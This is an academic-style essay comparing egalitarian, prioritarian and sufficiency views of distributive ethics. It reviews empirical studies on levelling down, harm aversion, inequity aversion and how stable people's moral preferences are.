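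Temkin therefore varies how everyone else is doing. In one version the sisters are the best-off people alive, in another they are the worst off, and in a third Andrea is the best off and Becky the worst off. On the priority view, Becky's finding the money matters equally in all three. Temkin thinks it matters more when others are doing better than she is. Readers who agree are responding to how Becky compares with other people, not only to how good her life is.

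Temkin accepts that levelling down improves an outcome in one respect. He argues that the levelling-down objection relies on the assumption that nothing can make an outcome better unless it is good for someone. Most people reject this assumption, because they think it is bad if vicious sinners fare better than saints, even if the saints lose nothing by it. The example shows that desert may matter apart from anyone's welfare, but not that equality does. Someone could accept the point about sinners and still see nothing good in everyone being blind.

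### Where the formulas disagree

Suppose that an outcome gives two people welfare x and y. An egalitarian might score it as

total − k × gap

where k is the weight on equality. A prioritarian scores it as

g(x) + g(y)

where g is a concave function, meaning that it rises more slowly the higher a person's welfare already is. Someone who gives extra weight only below a threshold can use

total − m × (total shortfall below the threshold)

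With m = 3, a unit of welfare counts four times as much below the threshold as above it. (Crisp's own principle is stricter, since gains above the threshold can never outweigh non-trivial gains below it.)

These are the scores for three outcomes:

| Rule | (100, 50) | (50, 50) | (70, 60) | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total − 0.4 × gap | 130 | 100 | 126 | (100, 50) |
| Total − 0.8 × gap | 110 | 100 | 122 | (70, 60) |
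| Total − 4 × gap | −50 | 100 | 90 | (50, 50) |
| Sum of square roots | 17.1 | 14.1 | 16.1 | (100, 50) |
| Sum of −10,000/w², where w is a person's welfare | −5.0 | −8.0 | −4.8 | (70, 60) |
| Total − 3 × shortfall below 60 | 120 | 40 | 130 | (70, 60) |
| Total − 3 × shortfall below 40 | 150 | 100 | 130 | (100, 50) |

A choice between (100, 50) and (70, 60) reveals almost nothing about which view a person holds, because each view can favour either outcome. The choice between (100, 50) and (50, 50) is more informative. Prioritarians and believers in sufficiency never pick (50, 50), since it helps nobody, but an egalitarian picks it when k is above 1.

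When k is 1 or less, the overlap with priority for the worse-off person is complete. For two people, the gap equals the total minus twice the lower score, so

total − k × gap = (1 − k) × total + 2k × (lower score)

This ranks outcomes exactly as Charness and Rabin's criterion does, with δ = 2k/(1 + k). Somebody who dislikes gaps and somebody who cares only about the total and the worse-off person can therefore rank every pair of outcomes for two people the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the more general result that any prioritarian ranking, for any number of people, is the same as a ranking by total welfare minus some measure of inequality. The two sides may therefore differ only in their reasons for ranking outcomes as they do.

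Adding a third person can distinguish egalitarians from prioritarians without any levelling down. Suppose the choice is again between (100, 50) and (70, 60), and a third person has 50 either way. An egalitarian who subtracts 0.4 times the sum of all three gaps from the total scores the options at 160 and 164, and chooses (70, 60). If the third person has 100 instead, the scores are 210 and 198, and the egalitarian switches to (100, 50). A prioritarian never switches, because the third person has the same amount under both options. This is a numerical version of Temkin's test with the two sisters.

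Researchers could identify someone who cares only that everyone has enough by offering a choice between two distributions, (100, 80) and (90, 90). If 60 is enough for each person, such a chooser would be indifferent, while egalitarians and prioritarians would choose (90, 90).

### Taking meals again

The cold-water choices can't separate concern for equality from concern for the worst-off person. The orphanage choices between taking 23 meals from one child and spreading the loss more evenly can't either, because the more even loss also spared the child who would have lost most.

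In *Equality, efficiency, and sufficiency*, Palmer, Paton and colleagues gave 24 university students and staff a hypothetical version of the orphanage task. Each recipient had 28 meals, and participants chose between taking meals from one person and a larger number from two others. Participants used a mouse to move the cursor from the bottom of the screen to their choice, and the researchers recorded how far it strayed towards the rejected option.

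The task used four types of choice, with eight trials of each. The table gives an example of each type, in which the alternative was to take 23 meals from one person. The last column applies a purely prioritarian rule, which adds up the natural logarithms of the three people's remaining meals.

| Meals taken from the other two | Participants' choices to take from one person, all trials of this type | Lead of taking from one person under the logarithmic rule |
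| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 and 13 | 24% | −0.47 |
| 15 and 15 | 44% | −0.19 |
| 21 and 5 | 49% | −0.14 |
| 19 and 19 | 69% | +0.55 |

Palmer and colleagues take the percentages as a sign that people weigh equality against efficiency. They concede that a single value could explain the choices but say it isn't clear what that value might be. The priority view is one candidate, since the logarithmic rule puts the four types in the right order without any term for equality. The experiment therefore can't show that the participants cared about equality, though four averages are too easy to fit for the rule's success to show that they were indifferent to it.

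The cursor tended to stray furthest in the types of choice that divided participants most evenly. This doesn't settle the matter either, because people might hesitate like this whether they are torn between two values or have one value and find the options about equally good.

After seeing the data, Palmer and colleagues also looked for signs that participants cared about people having enough. Participants chose the efficient option 60 per cent of the time when nobody could lose more than 15 meals, but 38 per cent of the time when someone could lose 27 of their 28. The Gini formula that Hsu and colleagues used doesn't predict such a change. It treats a choice between taking 15 meals from one person and 9 from each of two others the same as a choice between taking 23 from one and 13 from each of two others, because in both cases spreading the loss takes three more meals in total and lowers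 the coefficient by the same amount. Under the logarithmic rule, the two options are nearly tied when the losses are smaller, but spreading the loss is clearly better when they are larger.

This is good evidence that people care how little a recipient has left. It is weaker evidence for a threshold, because a smooth increase in concern would produce the same result. Participants also did not know how long the meals had to last, so they could only guess how many were enough.

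### Studies that offered levelling down

Roets and colleagues found, using bonus and penalty points, that some people choose equality even when it helps nobody. A few points are a small loss, but health researchers have offered similar choices with years of life at stake.

In *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026) asked Dutch adults to choose between two health programmes for two groups with healthy life expectancies of 74 and 62 years. The first programme always raised these to 81 and 65. The second raised the better-off group to 77 and the worse-off group to between 64 and 70, depending on the question. In one question, it raised the worse-off group to 65, so it gave the better-off group four fewer years than the first programme and the worse-off group the same number.

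Among the 472 people who passed the quality checks, 13.8 per cent preferred the second programme in that question. Robson and colleagues classify them as egalitarians and another 73.1 per cent as prioritarians, who accepted less total health to benefit the worse-off group but refused to level down.

That label claims too much, because an egalitarian with a k between 0 and 1 would answer in the same way. The median respondent found (81, 65) about as good as (77, 66.5). Robson and colleagues describe this person with a concave function whose inequality aversion parameter is 5.36, but total − 0.45 × gap fits the same switch. Only the 13.8 per cent revealed a preference for equality that the priority view can't explain. (Another 3.3 per cent gave up total health to favour the better-off group, which fits neither view.)

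Some of the 13.8 per cent may have misunderstood the questions. The most extreme egalitarians always chose the second programme, even when it gave both groups equal or smaller gains than the first. They made up 19.8 per cent of the classifiable people with low-quality responses but only 4.9 per cent of those with high-quality ones.

Comerford, Tufte-Hewett and Bridger (2023), in *Public preferences to trade-off gains in total health for health equality*, asked 495 people in Britain and the United States to choose between two programmes. The first added 1.7 years to the lives of the richest fifth and 1.3 to those of the poorest fifth. The second added 1.3 and 1.1 years, though the article also gives the last figure as 1.2. The second programme is worse for both groups, but 31.4 per cent levelled down by choosing it. The share was 36.2 per cent when the illness had no name and 26.4 per cent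 when it was COVID-19. People who levelled down were also much more likely to contradict themselves elsewhere in the survey, so confusion probably explains some of these answers. It may not explain all of them, since people who believed that the rich outlived the poor by a wider margin were more likely to level down.

Comerford and colleagues also describe a Spanish survey in which 558 of 973 people preferred two extra years for the lower social class alone to two extra years for everyone. In *Is more health always better?*, Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2009) revised the questionnaire and again found people turning down health gains that would have left nobody worse off. Respondents might have been thinking about the higher class's other advantages, but answers in the Dutch study hardly changed when the researchers labelled the groups rich and poor.

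These surveys suggest that a minority of people value equality separately from compassion. The size of that minority is uncertain, and it seems to shrink when people understand the choice well. The surveys don't show whether everyone else does too, because a person can value equality without valuing it enough to level down.

Equality and priority both imply that an outcome improves when a better-off person gives something to a worse-off person and the gap between them shrinks. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, report that a large fraction of participants across many studies do not accept this principle. They also find that people care a great deal about whether income differences come from luck or effort. This concern fits Temkin's idea of fairness better than it fits compassion for the badly off, since poverty hurts people whatever caused it.

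### Whether all moral judgment is about harm

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein make a broader claim than any of these philosophers. They argue that people judge an act to be wrong when they perceive someone harming a vulnerable victim, and judge it worse the more harm they perceive. The harm need not be physical or obvious to others. On this theory, people who object to an unequal division see the person with less as a victim, so concern about fairness is a form of concern about harm.

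If everyone's moral judgments depend on harm, people must disagree for some other reason. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind* that liberals and conservatives make different assumptions about who is vulnerable. For example, two voters who both want to prevent suffering might disagree about a policing policy because one worries mainly about suspects and the other about officers.

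Differences in perception can look like differences in values. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a study by Kuhn (2013) of Germans from the former East and West. Easterners wanted more redistribution, but they also believed that existing wages were more unequal, and the two groups wanted the same amount of inequality to remain. A researcher who asked only about redistribution would have wrongly concluded that easterners were more averse to inequality, and might have attributed this to the values of communism.

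Moral foundations theory, the best-known rival to the harm-based theory, treats care and fairness as separate concerns, and psychologists have used it to design a forced-choice task in which such concerns compete. Levelling down is a problem for the harm-based theory because the more equal outcome seems to harm people and benefit nobody. Its defenders can reply that inequality itself hurts. Comerford and colleagues cite evidence that people of lower rank are less satisfied with their lives and more distressed, whatever their absolute conditions. Someone who turns down longer lives for both groups may be trying to prevent that distress.

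The reply is reasonable, but if researchers inferred the harm from the choice, no result could count against the theory. They would need to ask participants beforehand how much each person would suffer under each option. If the more equal option remained popular among people who expected it to cause more suffering and relieve none, harm would not explain their choice. Parfit's Divided World would make a good test, because people who never learn of each other's existence can't feel inferior to each other.

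Even a successful harm-based theory would leave the cold-water choice unresolved. The volunteers knew how many seconds each person would suffer, and the recipients were strangers, so different assumptions about who was vulnerable can't easily explain why some volunteers spared the single person much more often than others did. The volunteers may have disagreed about how much the hundredth second hurts compared with the tenth. Researchers could check this by asking volunteers to rate the pain of each duration. If volunteers with the same ratings still chose differently, they would be disagreeing about how to weigh one person's severe pain against a larger total of milder pain.

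## Do measured harm aversion and inequity aversion predict which value wins?

A person who hates causing pain seems likely to keep the total pain low in the cold-water choice, and a person who hates unequal outcomes seems likely to spare the single individual. If so, researchers could measure both sensitivities and predict how someone would settle the conflict. The weights in most of the experiments so far can't show whether this works, because researchers calculated them from the same choices they describe.

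### Fitting choices and predicting them

Suppose ten volunteers each see the same pair of options ten times: 120 seconds for one person, or 45 seconds for each of four. They choose by tossing a coin each time. One volunteer spares the single person seven times, and another does so three times. With c at 0.05, Charness and Rabin's criterion gives the first volunteer a δ of 0.57 and the second a δ of 0.32. A researcher can fit every volunteer this way and get a correlation of 1 between the fitted and actual proportions, but the weights will be useless for predicting the next ten tosses.

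In the real cold-water experiment, Zoh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the proportion of choices in which people spared the single person and the proportion their model gave. The model can therefore describe the participants, but the coin-tossers' weights described them too. There are better reasons to take the model seriously. Participants responded to the durations in an orderly way, and the researchers chose between models using a criterion that estimates how well each would predict a choice left out of the fitting. They also simulated people with known weights and thresholds and recovered numbers close to the true ones, which shows that the method works if people choose as the model assumes.

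Li and colleagues used cross-validation, which is a harder test because the model has to predict choices it has not seen. This is enough to predict a person's choices if you can watch them make many similar ones. But the weight is still estimated from the same conflict as the choices it predicts, so a high weight on equality might mean that inequality bothers the person, or it might reflect something else, such as sympathy for lone victims.

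### A test that would count

To test whether harm aversion and inequity aversion predict the choice, researchers would have to measure each one using decisions that don't involve the other. For harm aversion, they could ask how much of their own money participants would give up to shorten one stranger's time in the cold water. For inequity aversion, they could ask how much participants would pay to divide a fixed total of pain more evenly between two strangers, for example by changing 80 and 20 seconds to 50 and 50. They would then record a prediction for each participant before offering choices in which spreading the pain adds to the total.

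To illustrate the predictions, suppose three people must each choose between 120 seconds of pain for one person and 45 seconds for each of four others. Sparing the one person adds 60 seconds of pain in total but reduces the gap between the heaviest and lightest burdens from 120 seconds to 45.

| Person | Would pay to avoid a second of pain | Would pay to close the gap by a second | Value of avoiding 60 seconds of pain | Value of closing the gap by 75 seconds | Prediction |
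| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1p | 2p | 60p | 150p | Spares the single person |
| Ben | 4p | 2p | 240p | 150p | Spares the group |
| Cara | 4p | 8p | 240p | 600p | Spares the single person |

Cara is exactly as averse to harm as Ben, but she should make the same choice as Ana. A person's harm aversion therefore predicts little unless it is compared with their inequity aversion, and someone who is highly sensitive to both may not lean either way. Because both tasks ask for the participant's own money, a generous person will pay more in each, so generosity cancels out when the researchers compare the two amounts.

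No published study seems to have tested people in exactly this way. Researchers have instead used questionnaires, choices in which the participant's own money is at stake, or conflicts with some third value. As Yu and colleagues note, studies of harm aversion in judgments have typically used very different methods from studies of harm aversion in decisions, so a score from one kind of study may not carry over to another.

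Self-interest is especially hard to rule out as an explanation. *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice* (2018) re-examines a game in which the chooser can give everyone 13 units, or take 15 and give the other two people 23 and 13. Earlier research found that when the instructions presented the equal division as the moral option, people who chose it were also more generous in other games. But the unequal division gives the chooser two more units, so selfish people have a reason to pick it whatever they think of equality. At worst, their choices could account for the whole association.

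### Care and fairness in quick choices

The study closest to the ideal test is *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (Ahluwalia-McMeddes, Moore and colleagues, 2024). It uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care is close to compassion, but fairness includes other concerns besides equal treatment, such as not cheating.

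In the first experiment, 75 British students filled in a questionnaire that measured how much they cared about each of the five concerns. They also made 160 quick choices between words or phrases that stood for different concerns. For example, they might decide whether it is better to treat everyone equally or to protect defenceless animals. Each concern appeared in 64 of the choices. On average, the students picked care 70 per cent of the times it appeared, and fairness 57 per cent.

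Students who rated care highly also tended to choose it, with a correlation of 0.47. For fairness, the correlation was only 0.20 and not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.47 means that about 66 per cent of students in the top half for self-rated care would also be in the top half for choosing care. The figure would be 56 per cent with a correlation of 0.20, and 50 per cent with no correlation.

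The weak result for fairness was probably due to chance or to the student sample. With 75 people, the true correlation with choices could easily lie anywhere from 0.27 to 0.63 for care, and from about zero to 0.41 for fairness. In a later experiment with 700 British adults, the two correlations were almost the same, at 0.37 for care and 0.35 for fairness.

Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people were deliberately making their choices match their stated beliefs. In one, some of the 99 students had to count high-pitched tones while they chose. In the other, about half of the 89 students drank alcohol first. Neither the counting nor the alcohol changed how well the questionnaire matched the choices, though students often counted poorly and the researchers didn't measure blood alcohol.

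The researchers made these comparisons by measuring how closely the order of a person's five concerns on the questionnaire matched their order in the choices. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), the average was between 0.47 and 0.61 across the four experiments. These averages overstate how well the questionnaire captures differences between individuals, because one participant's questionnaire would partly match another's choices. In the first and last experiments, participants on average put care and fairness above the other three concerns both on the questionnaire and in their choices.

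In the first experiment, students chose the concern they had rated higher in 64 per cent of contests. Many of these contests were probably easy to predict, because they set care or fairness against a concern that the student rated much lower. Care and fairness had the same average rating, 3.9 out of 5, so contests between those two are likely among the hardest to predict. The response times fit this, since students took longer to build up a preference when they rated two concerns about equally.

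### Correcting for an unreliable questionnaire

A questionnaire may predict poorly because the trait it measures doesn't matter, or because it measures the trait unreliably. A scale's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people rather than noise. Psychologists often estimate it from how consistently people answer the scale's items. In the first experiment by Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues, the estimates were only 0.38 for care and 0.55 for fairness.

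Noise weakens a correlation, and a standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the questionnaire)

Correcting for reliability gives a correlation of 0.76 for care (0.47 / √0.38) and 0.27 for fairness (0.20 / √0.55). In the experiment with 700 adults, the reliabilities were 0.62 for care and 0.65 for fairness, and the corrected correlations are 0.47 and 0.43.

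The figure of 0.76 is too high to rely on. Applying the same correction to the whole range from 0.27 to 0.63 gives 0.44 to 1.02, and a correlation can't be above 1. The estimate of reliability also assumes that every item on a scale measures the same thing. A questionnaire that deliberately covers several sides of care will score low on consistency even if people answer it accurately, and the correction will then be too large. But the formula above ignores noise in the quick choices, which would make the correction too small. Even a perfect correction would describe an error-free questionnaire that nobody has, so anyone predicting a choice now must use the real one, with its lower correlation.

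### Which of the two concerns is stronger

None of these correlations directly measures whether care beats fairness. Only 16 of care's 64 contests were against fairness, so a student who always chose care and fairness over loyalty, authority and purity would score highly on both.

A closer test is to subtract each person's rating of fairness from their rating of care, do the same with their scores for the choices, and correlate the two differences. Calculated from the published correlations, the result is about 0.38 for the 75 students and 0.30 for the 700 adults. People who say they care more about preventing suffering than about fairness therefore tend to choose that way, but the tendency is modest. With a correlation of 0.30, about 60 per cent of the people in the top half on the first difference will be in the top half on the second.

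The difference between two ratings is also much less reliable than either rating. If both vary by about the same amount, its reliability is

(average reliability − correlation between the ratings) / (1 − correlation between the ratings)

Among the 700 adults, people who rated care highly also tended to rate fairness highly, with a correlation of 0.56. The two scales have an average reliability of 0.635, so the reliability of the difference between them is (0.635 − 0.56) / 0.44, or about 0.17. It is this low because the scales share most of their reliable variation, and subtracting one score from the other removes what they share.

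Correcting the correlation of 0.30 for a reliability of 0.17 raises it to about 0.7. If the two scales were more reliable than their consistency suggests, at 0.75 each, the corrected correlation would be about 0.46. A defender of personal weights can reasonably hope that better questionnaires would predict the choice much better, but we can't tell from these data how much better, because the correction depends so heavily on the assumed reliability.

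Conflicts between other values should be easier to predict. Among the same 700 adults, ratings of fairness and loyalty correlated at only 0.04, and the reliability of the difference between them is about 0.7. This may help explain why Waytz and colleagues, cited by Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues, found that the trade-off people make between fairness and loyalty predicts their attitudes to whistleblowing. In one of the studies, Waytz and colleagues measured this trade-off as the difference between two questionnaire scores. The same approach may not work for compassion and equality, which many people value together.

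### Paying to stop someone's pain

Choosing between phrases costs nothing, so some researchers have tested whether these sensitivities predict behaviour with real money. *Moral Chivalry* (FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 57 adults in Britain received £20 and made 20 decisions. Each time, they could give up as much as £1 to weaken or prevent an electric shock to another person, and they watched that person's reaction on video. The researchers told them they might receive up to ten times whatever they had left.

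Participants then answered a questionnaire about how much money they would need to be paid to violate various moral norms. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on harm kept about £1.67 less of the £20. The relationship was clear only when the person receiving the shocks was a woman, and it was stronger among male participants.

The results are less clear-cut than the article's summary, which says that concerns about harm affected costly altruism and concerns about fairness did not. Fairness scores did not change the effect of the participant's gender or that of the person receiving the shocks. But a model with fairness scores explained about as much of the variation in money kept as the same model with harm scores. Both models also included both people's genders, which may account for much of the variation explained.

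FeldmanHall and colleagues also gave the questionnaire after the shocks, so participants who had just kept most of their money may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. The questionnaire asked about trading morality for money, which is very close to what the participants had been doing. The study gives some evidence that harm sensitivity predicts how selfishly people behave, but it can't show how they would divide pain between strangers when they have nothing to gain.

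### Whether compassionate people also dislike inequality

In the example of Ana, Ben and Cara, harm aversion and inequity aversion are hard to use as predictors if they usually rise together. In *Explaining Individual Differences in Advantageous Inequity Aversion by Social-Affective Trait Dimensions*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2021) investigated whether callous people are less bothered by having more than others. They fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula to choices between 10 points each and an unequal division.

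Their first participants were 67 boys in a Chinese correctional institution. The value of b, which measures the dislike of being ahead, was 0.75 for the more callous half and 1.14 for the less callous half. The more callous half's value is about a third lower, although the researchers put the difference at almost 50 per cent. The two halves had a similar dislike of being behind.

The second study found the same pattern among 2,250 university students. Students with fewer compassionate emotions, such as guilt and concern for the unfortunate, were less bothered by being ahead. This relationship accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in b, a correlation of roughly 0.12, although the researchers describe it as strong. With a correlation this weak, many students must score high on one measure and low on the other, and a prediction would be most useful for these students.

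The gap between 0.12 here and 0.56 in the British questionnaires is probably due largely to method. People who tend to agree with moral statements will score highly on every questionnaire, but in a game they have a reason to keep the points. The games have a different problem, which is that a compassionate student might give up points to help the other player without caring whether the two end up equal.

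People may also split money evenly out of politeness. Zhao's *Compassion and Politeness in Norm-Salient Dictator Games* discusses earlier findings from the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say. The personality trait agreeableness has two sides, compassion and politeness, and it was politeness, the tendency to follow social norms, that predicted fair divisions. If people share equally because they think others expect it, their choices in this game may not predict what they do in the cold-water task, where the expected answer is much less obvious.

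### Whether compassion makes people partial

Many people worry that compassion leads people to favour whoever is nearby or easy to picture. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues) compared 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public. The organ donors scored higher than the public on empathy, and the effective altruists scored higher on several tests of reasoning.

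In all three groups, people with more empathy expressed more concern for those outside their own circle, even after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability. In the two altruistic groups, both empathy and reasoning ability were associated with choosing more effective charities. So a high compassion score doesn't mean that a person will favor those close to them, at least in choices like these. However, Law and colleagues use "equity" to mean impartial concern for near and distant people, and an impartial person can still prefer the least total pain, even if it is distributed unevenly.

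A person's moral views may predict more than their emotions do. In *Instrumental harm and impartial beneficence distinctively frame cognitive representations*, Zoh, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether people think it acceptable to harm some for a greater good, and whether they think everyone's welfare matters equally. Among 254 participants, those with similar views on either question showed similar patterns of moral judgments and decisions. Accepting harm for a greater good is close to the opposite of harm aversion, but it is a principle rather than a sensitivity, and a person who hates causing pain could still reluctantly accept it. In brain scans of 68 people, those with similar views processed the features of a choice similarly even when they chose differently, so sharing a view does not guarantee making the same choice.

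### Making people feel more compassion

Correlations can't show whether compassion changes the choice or only occurs alongside something else that does. To test this, Batson and colleagues ran two experiments in 1995 in which they induced empathy in some participants and not in others. Participants assigned other people to tasks in one experiment, and in the other they could move a person called Sheri Summers into a group that would get help immediately. Those with induced empathy were significantly more likely than the others to act unjustly by favouring the person they felt for.

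In the first experiment, empathy led some participants to play favourites, but they still agreed with the others that this was less fair and less moral. A measure of compassion might therefore predict people's behaviour without predicting their moral judgments.

These experiments are good evidence that compassion for one person can override justice. Nobody seems to have repeated either one exactly, but related experiments have had similar results. In *Compassion for one reduces punishment for another* (Condon and DeSteno, 2010), participants saw someone cheat to earn more than others. They normally punished the cheater, but not when they had been led to feel compassion for somebody else.

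Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017) studied a conflict between compassion and honesty. Participants gave feedback to the writer of a poor essay. They were more likely to tell a kind lie if the researchers had made them feel compassion for the writer, and also if they were compassionate in general. This comes close to the ideal test, because a separately measured trait predicted which of two moral values would win. But the rival value was honesty rather than equality, and many people may find a white lie easier to excuse than an unfair division.

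Experiments on sharing money have had more mixed results. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports that asking people to imagine another person's perspective did not make them more generous in the dictator game. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, empathy increased giving among 50 participants, who watched videos of people in need, such as a helpless child in an orphanage. Seeing someone suffer may be more moving than imagining how they feel. *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* reports that several short exercises did not reliably raise empathy. When an exercise like this doesn't change people's choices, compassion may have no effect on those choices, or the exercise may not have increased compassion.

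In *Social value orientation modulates fairness decision-making in empathic contexts*, participants who felt empathy accepted unfair offers more often, and the increase was larger among those who already tended to consider others' interests. Compassionate people might therefore be the most willing to accept unfair treatment themselves, even if they would insist on fairness for others.

None of this research shows how induced compassion would affect the cold-water choice. Batson's participants felt for one particular person. A volunteer who pictures the single person enduring 120 seconds will want to spare that person, while one who pictures four people shivering may want to spare the group. A general compassion score doesn't show whom someone will picture, so even an accurate score could fail to predict the choice.

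### Inequity aversion, taxes and charity

*Inequality aversion predicts support for public and private redistribution* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of inequity aversion as a predictor. About 9,000 Danes aged 20 to 64 made 20 decisions about dividing real money with a stranger. In one, they could split the money evenly at 188 kroner each, or take up to 212 and leave the stranger as little as 112. The researchers then compared these decisions with answers to a survey question and with tax records of donations to charity.

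People who most disliked being ahead were 8 percentage points more likely to have given to humanitarian aid than people who disliked it least, after the researchers allowed for income, education and other factors. People who most disliked being behind were 5.5 points less likely to give. This makes sense because a donation narrows the gap with the poor but widens the gap with the rich. A single score for inequity aversion could therefore hide two opposite effects.

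Both dislikes predicted support for government action to reduce income differences. Moving from the lowest to the highest score on either raised support by about 10 percentage points, more than a third of the effect of income. That effect is substantial across a whole population but much less useful for predicting one person's view. Overall, 55 per cent of participants supported more redistribution, so a 10-point rise would take support from roughly 50 to 60 per cent. Someone with a high score would be somewhat more likely to agree than disagree, while someone with a low score would be about equally likely to do either.

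In a smaller British study, *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to evaluate different levels of life satisfaction for themselves and for society. A majority were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives, but this aversion was unrelated to their politics. This result may still be compatible with the Danish one. Before any adjustment for income and other factors, the Danish link with support for redistribution corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08, which a study of 300 people would miss about seven times in ten. Political alignment also covers many issues besides redistribution.

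Neither study required people to accept more suffering for the sake of equality. Taxes and donations can help the poor and reduce inequality at the same time, so compassion and equality often lead to the same choice.

### Punishing free riders

Punishment creates a clearer conflict, because it can reduce inequality by making someone worse off. Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, first measured whether 320 people in France leaned towards equal divisions or the largest total. In groups of four, they then decided how much to put into a common fund that benefited everyone, after which they could pay to punish other members. Each unit they spent took three from the person punished, so punishing someone richer narrowed the gap.

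Contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction, people more averse to inequality did not punish below-average givers more. Among participants who cared about others' payoffs, those who leaned towards equality punished slightly less, with a correlation of −0.17. That difference disappeared when the researchers compared broader types of people, including more selfish ones.

In an unplanned analysis, participants punished richer people more heavily when members started with very unequal amounts, by about three extra points for every 100 units of payoff. This pattern vanished if the experimenters first taxed everyone and shared out the proceeds. So people seemed to respond to inequality, even though their inequality aversion scores did not predict who punished. Andersson and colleagues suggest that the measure may not capture the kind of inequality aversion that leads to punishment.

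Harm aversion is another possible explanation. Someone who dislikes both inequality and hurting people has a reason to punish and a reason not to, just as Cara has strong reasons on both sides of the cold-water choice. The researchers measured only one of these dislikes. If people with more of one tend to have more of the other, the two effects could cancel out, and the measured dislike would appear unrelated to punishment.

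### How much a score would help

The best available estimate of how well people's self-rated priorities predict their choices between compassion and equality is a correlation of about 0.30 between those ratings and their quick choices. Using a person's rating to guess whether they are in the half of the population that more often chooses care would give the right answer about 60 per cent of the time. The ratings are more useful for comparing groups. Among 1,000 people who lean towards care and 1,000 who lean towards fairness, about 600 of the first group and 400 of the second would be in that half.

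People's sensitivities to two values are likely to predict their choices better when compassion conflicts with money or honesty than when it conflicts with equality, since a person can easily care a lot about one and little about the other. They should also predict better for people whose two scores are far apart. Most people's scores are close together, and for them small details of the case, such as who the victim is, may matter more than either score.

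The cold-water choice may be even harder to predict, because volunteers seemed to differ mainly in how much excess pain they would accept for one person, and neither harm aversion nor inequity aversion measures that threshold. Researchers could ask people for their threshold directly. The answer might predict the choices very well, but the question is so close to the choice itself that a good prediction would explain little about why people disagree.

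## Are a person's weights stable across time, wording and setting?

Even an exact measurement of how someone weighs compassion against equality would predict little if the result were different a week later, or if it changed whenever the experimenters called one option "fair". It would also be a poor basis for a rule, because the rule would depend on the day and the wording of the survey. Economists have mostly taken stability for granted. *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* points out that their models of social preferences implicitly assume that people who face the same decision again will decide the same way.

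### What repeated answers can show

People may change an answer because they made a mistake, they changed their mind, or something about the question changed. A hypothetical volunteer sees the same cold-water choice in six sessions. S means sparing the single person, and G means sparing the group.

| Reason for the changes | Answers in sessions 1 to 6 |
| --- | --- |
| Random error | S G S S S G |
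| A change of mind after session 3 | S S S G G G |
| Dependence on wording, when the experimenters call S "fair" in odd sessions and G "kind" in even ones | S G S G S G |

Slips are temporary, and under the logit rule they are most common when the two options are nearly tied. When people change their minds, the change persists, so answers agree less the further apart the sessions are. If the wording affects the choice, people return to their old answer whenever the old wording is used again. A researcher who didn't record the wording would mistake this effect for noise.

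Studies also count changes in different ways. Someone who spares the single person 90 per cent of the time departs from their usual answer 10 per cent of the time, but two of their answers picked at random will differ 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The first method makes even random answers look fairly steady, because someone who answers ten times by tossing a coin will, on average, depart from their more common answer only about 38 per cent of the time.

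### One or two weeks later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, whether someone should cause one death to save five. Participants rated six such dilemmas on a seven-point scale and rated them again six to eight days later. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66. Fourteen per cent of the ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, and these moved by 3.6 points on average. More than half of the participants (54 per cent) made at least one such reversal.

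Few of these changes look like considered changes of mind. When 241 of the participants rated the dilemmas a third time, those who had reversed a judgment between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing again. Random error would produce this pattern, because a single slip in the middle session counts as two reversals, one away from the usual answer and one back. Sixteen per cent of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and these participants made only about a fifth of the reversals.

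Scores on moral values questionnaires are no more stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite one study with retest correlations of 0.71 for concern about harm and 0.68 for concern about fairness, and another with correlations of only 0.51 and 0.46. The difference between the two scores would be even less stable. Its reliability would be only about 0.3, even with the higher correlations, if the two scores correlate as strongly as they did in Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues' sample of 700 British adults.

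Choices between patients come closer to a conflict between doing the most good and being fair. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In one pair, patient A had waited five years and would gain ten years of life, while patient B had waited three years and would gain twenty. The patients also differed in weight, dependents and ability to work. Participants chose A 53 per cent of the time.

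The main experiment had up to ten sessions over two weeks, and 52 people answered enough questions for the analysis. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in a shuffled layout. On the three easy pairs, participants departed from their usual answer 1 per cent of the time or less. On the three pairs that divided them, they did so 12 to 14 per cent of the time, which means that roughly a fifth of any two answers from the same person would differ. Only five people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. In a smaller experiment with 19 people, the rate was 10 per cent on the one pair that clearly divided them. (The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent, but its detailed results go no higher than 14.)

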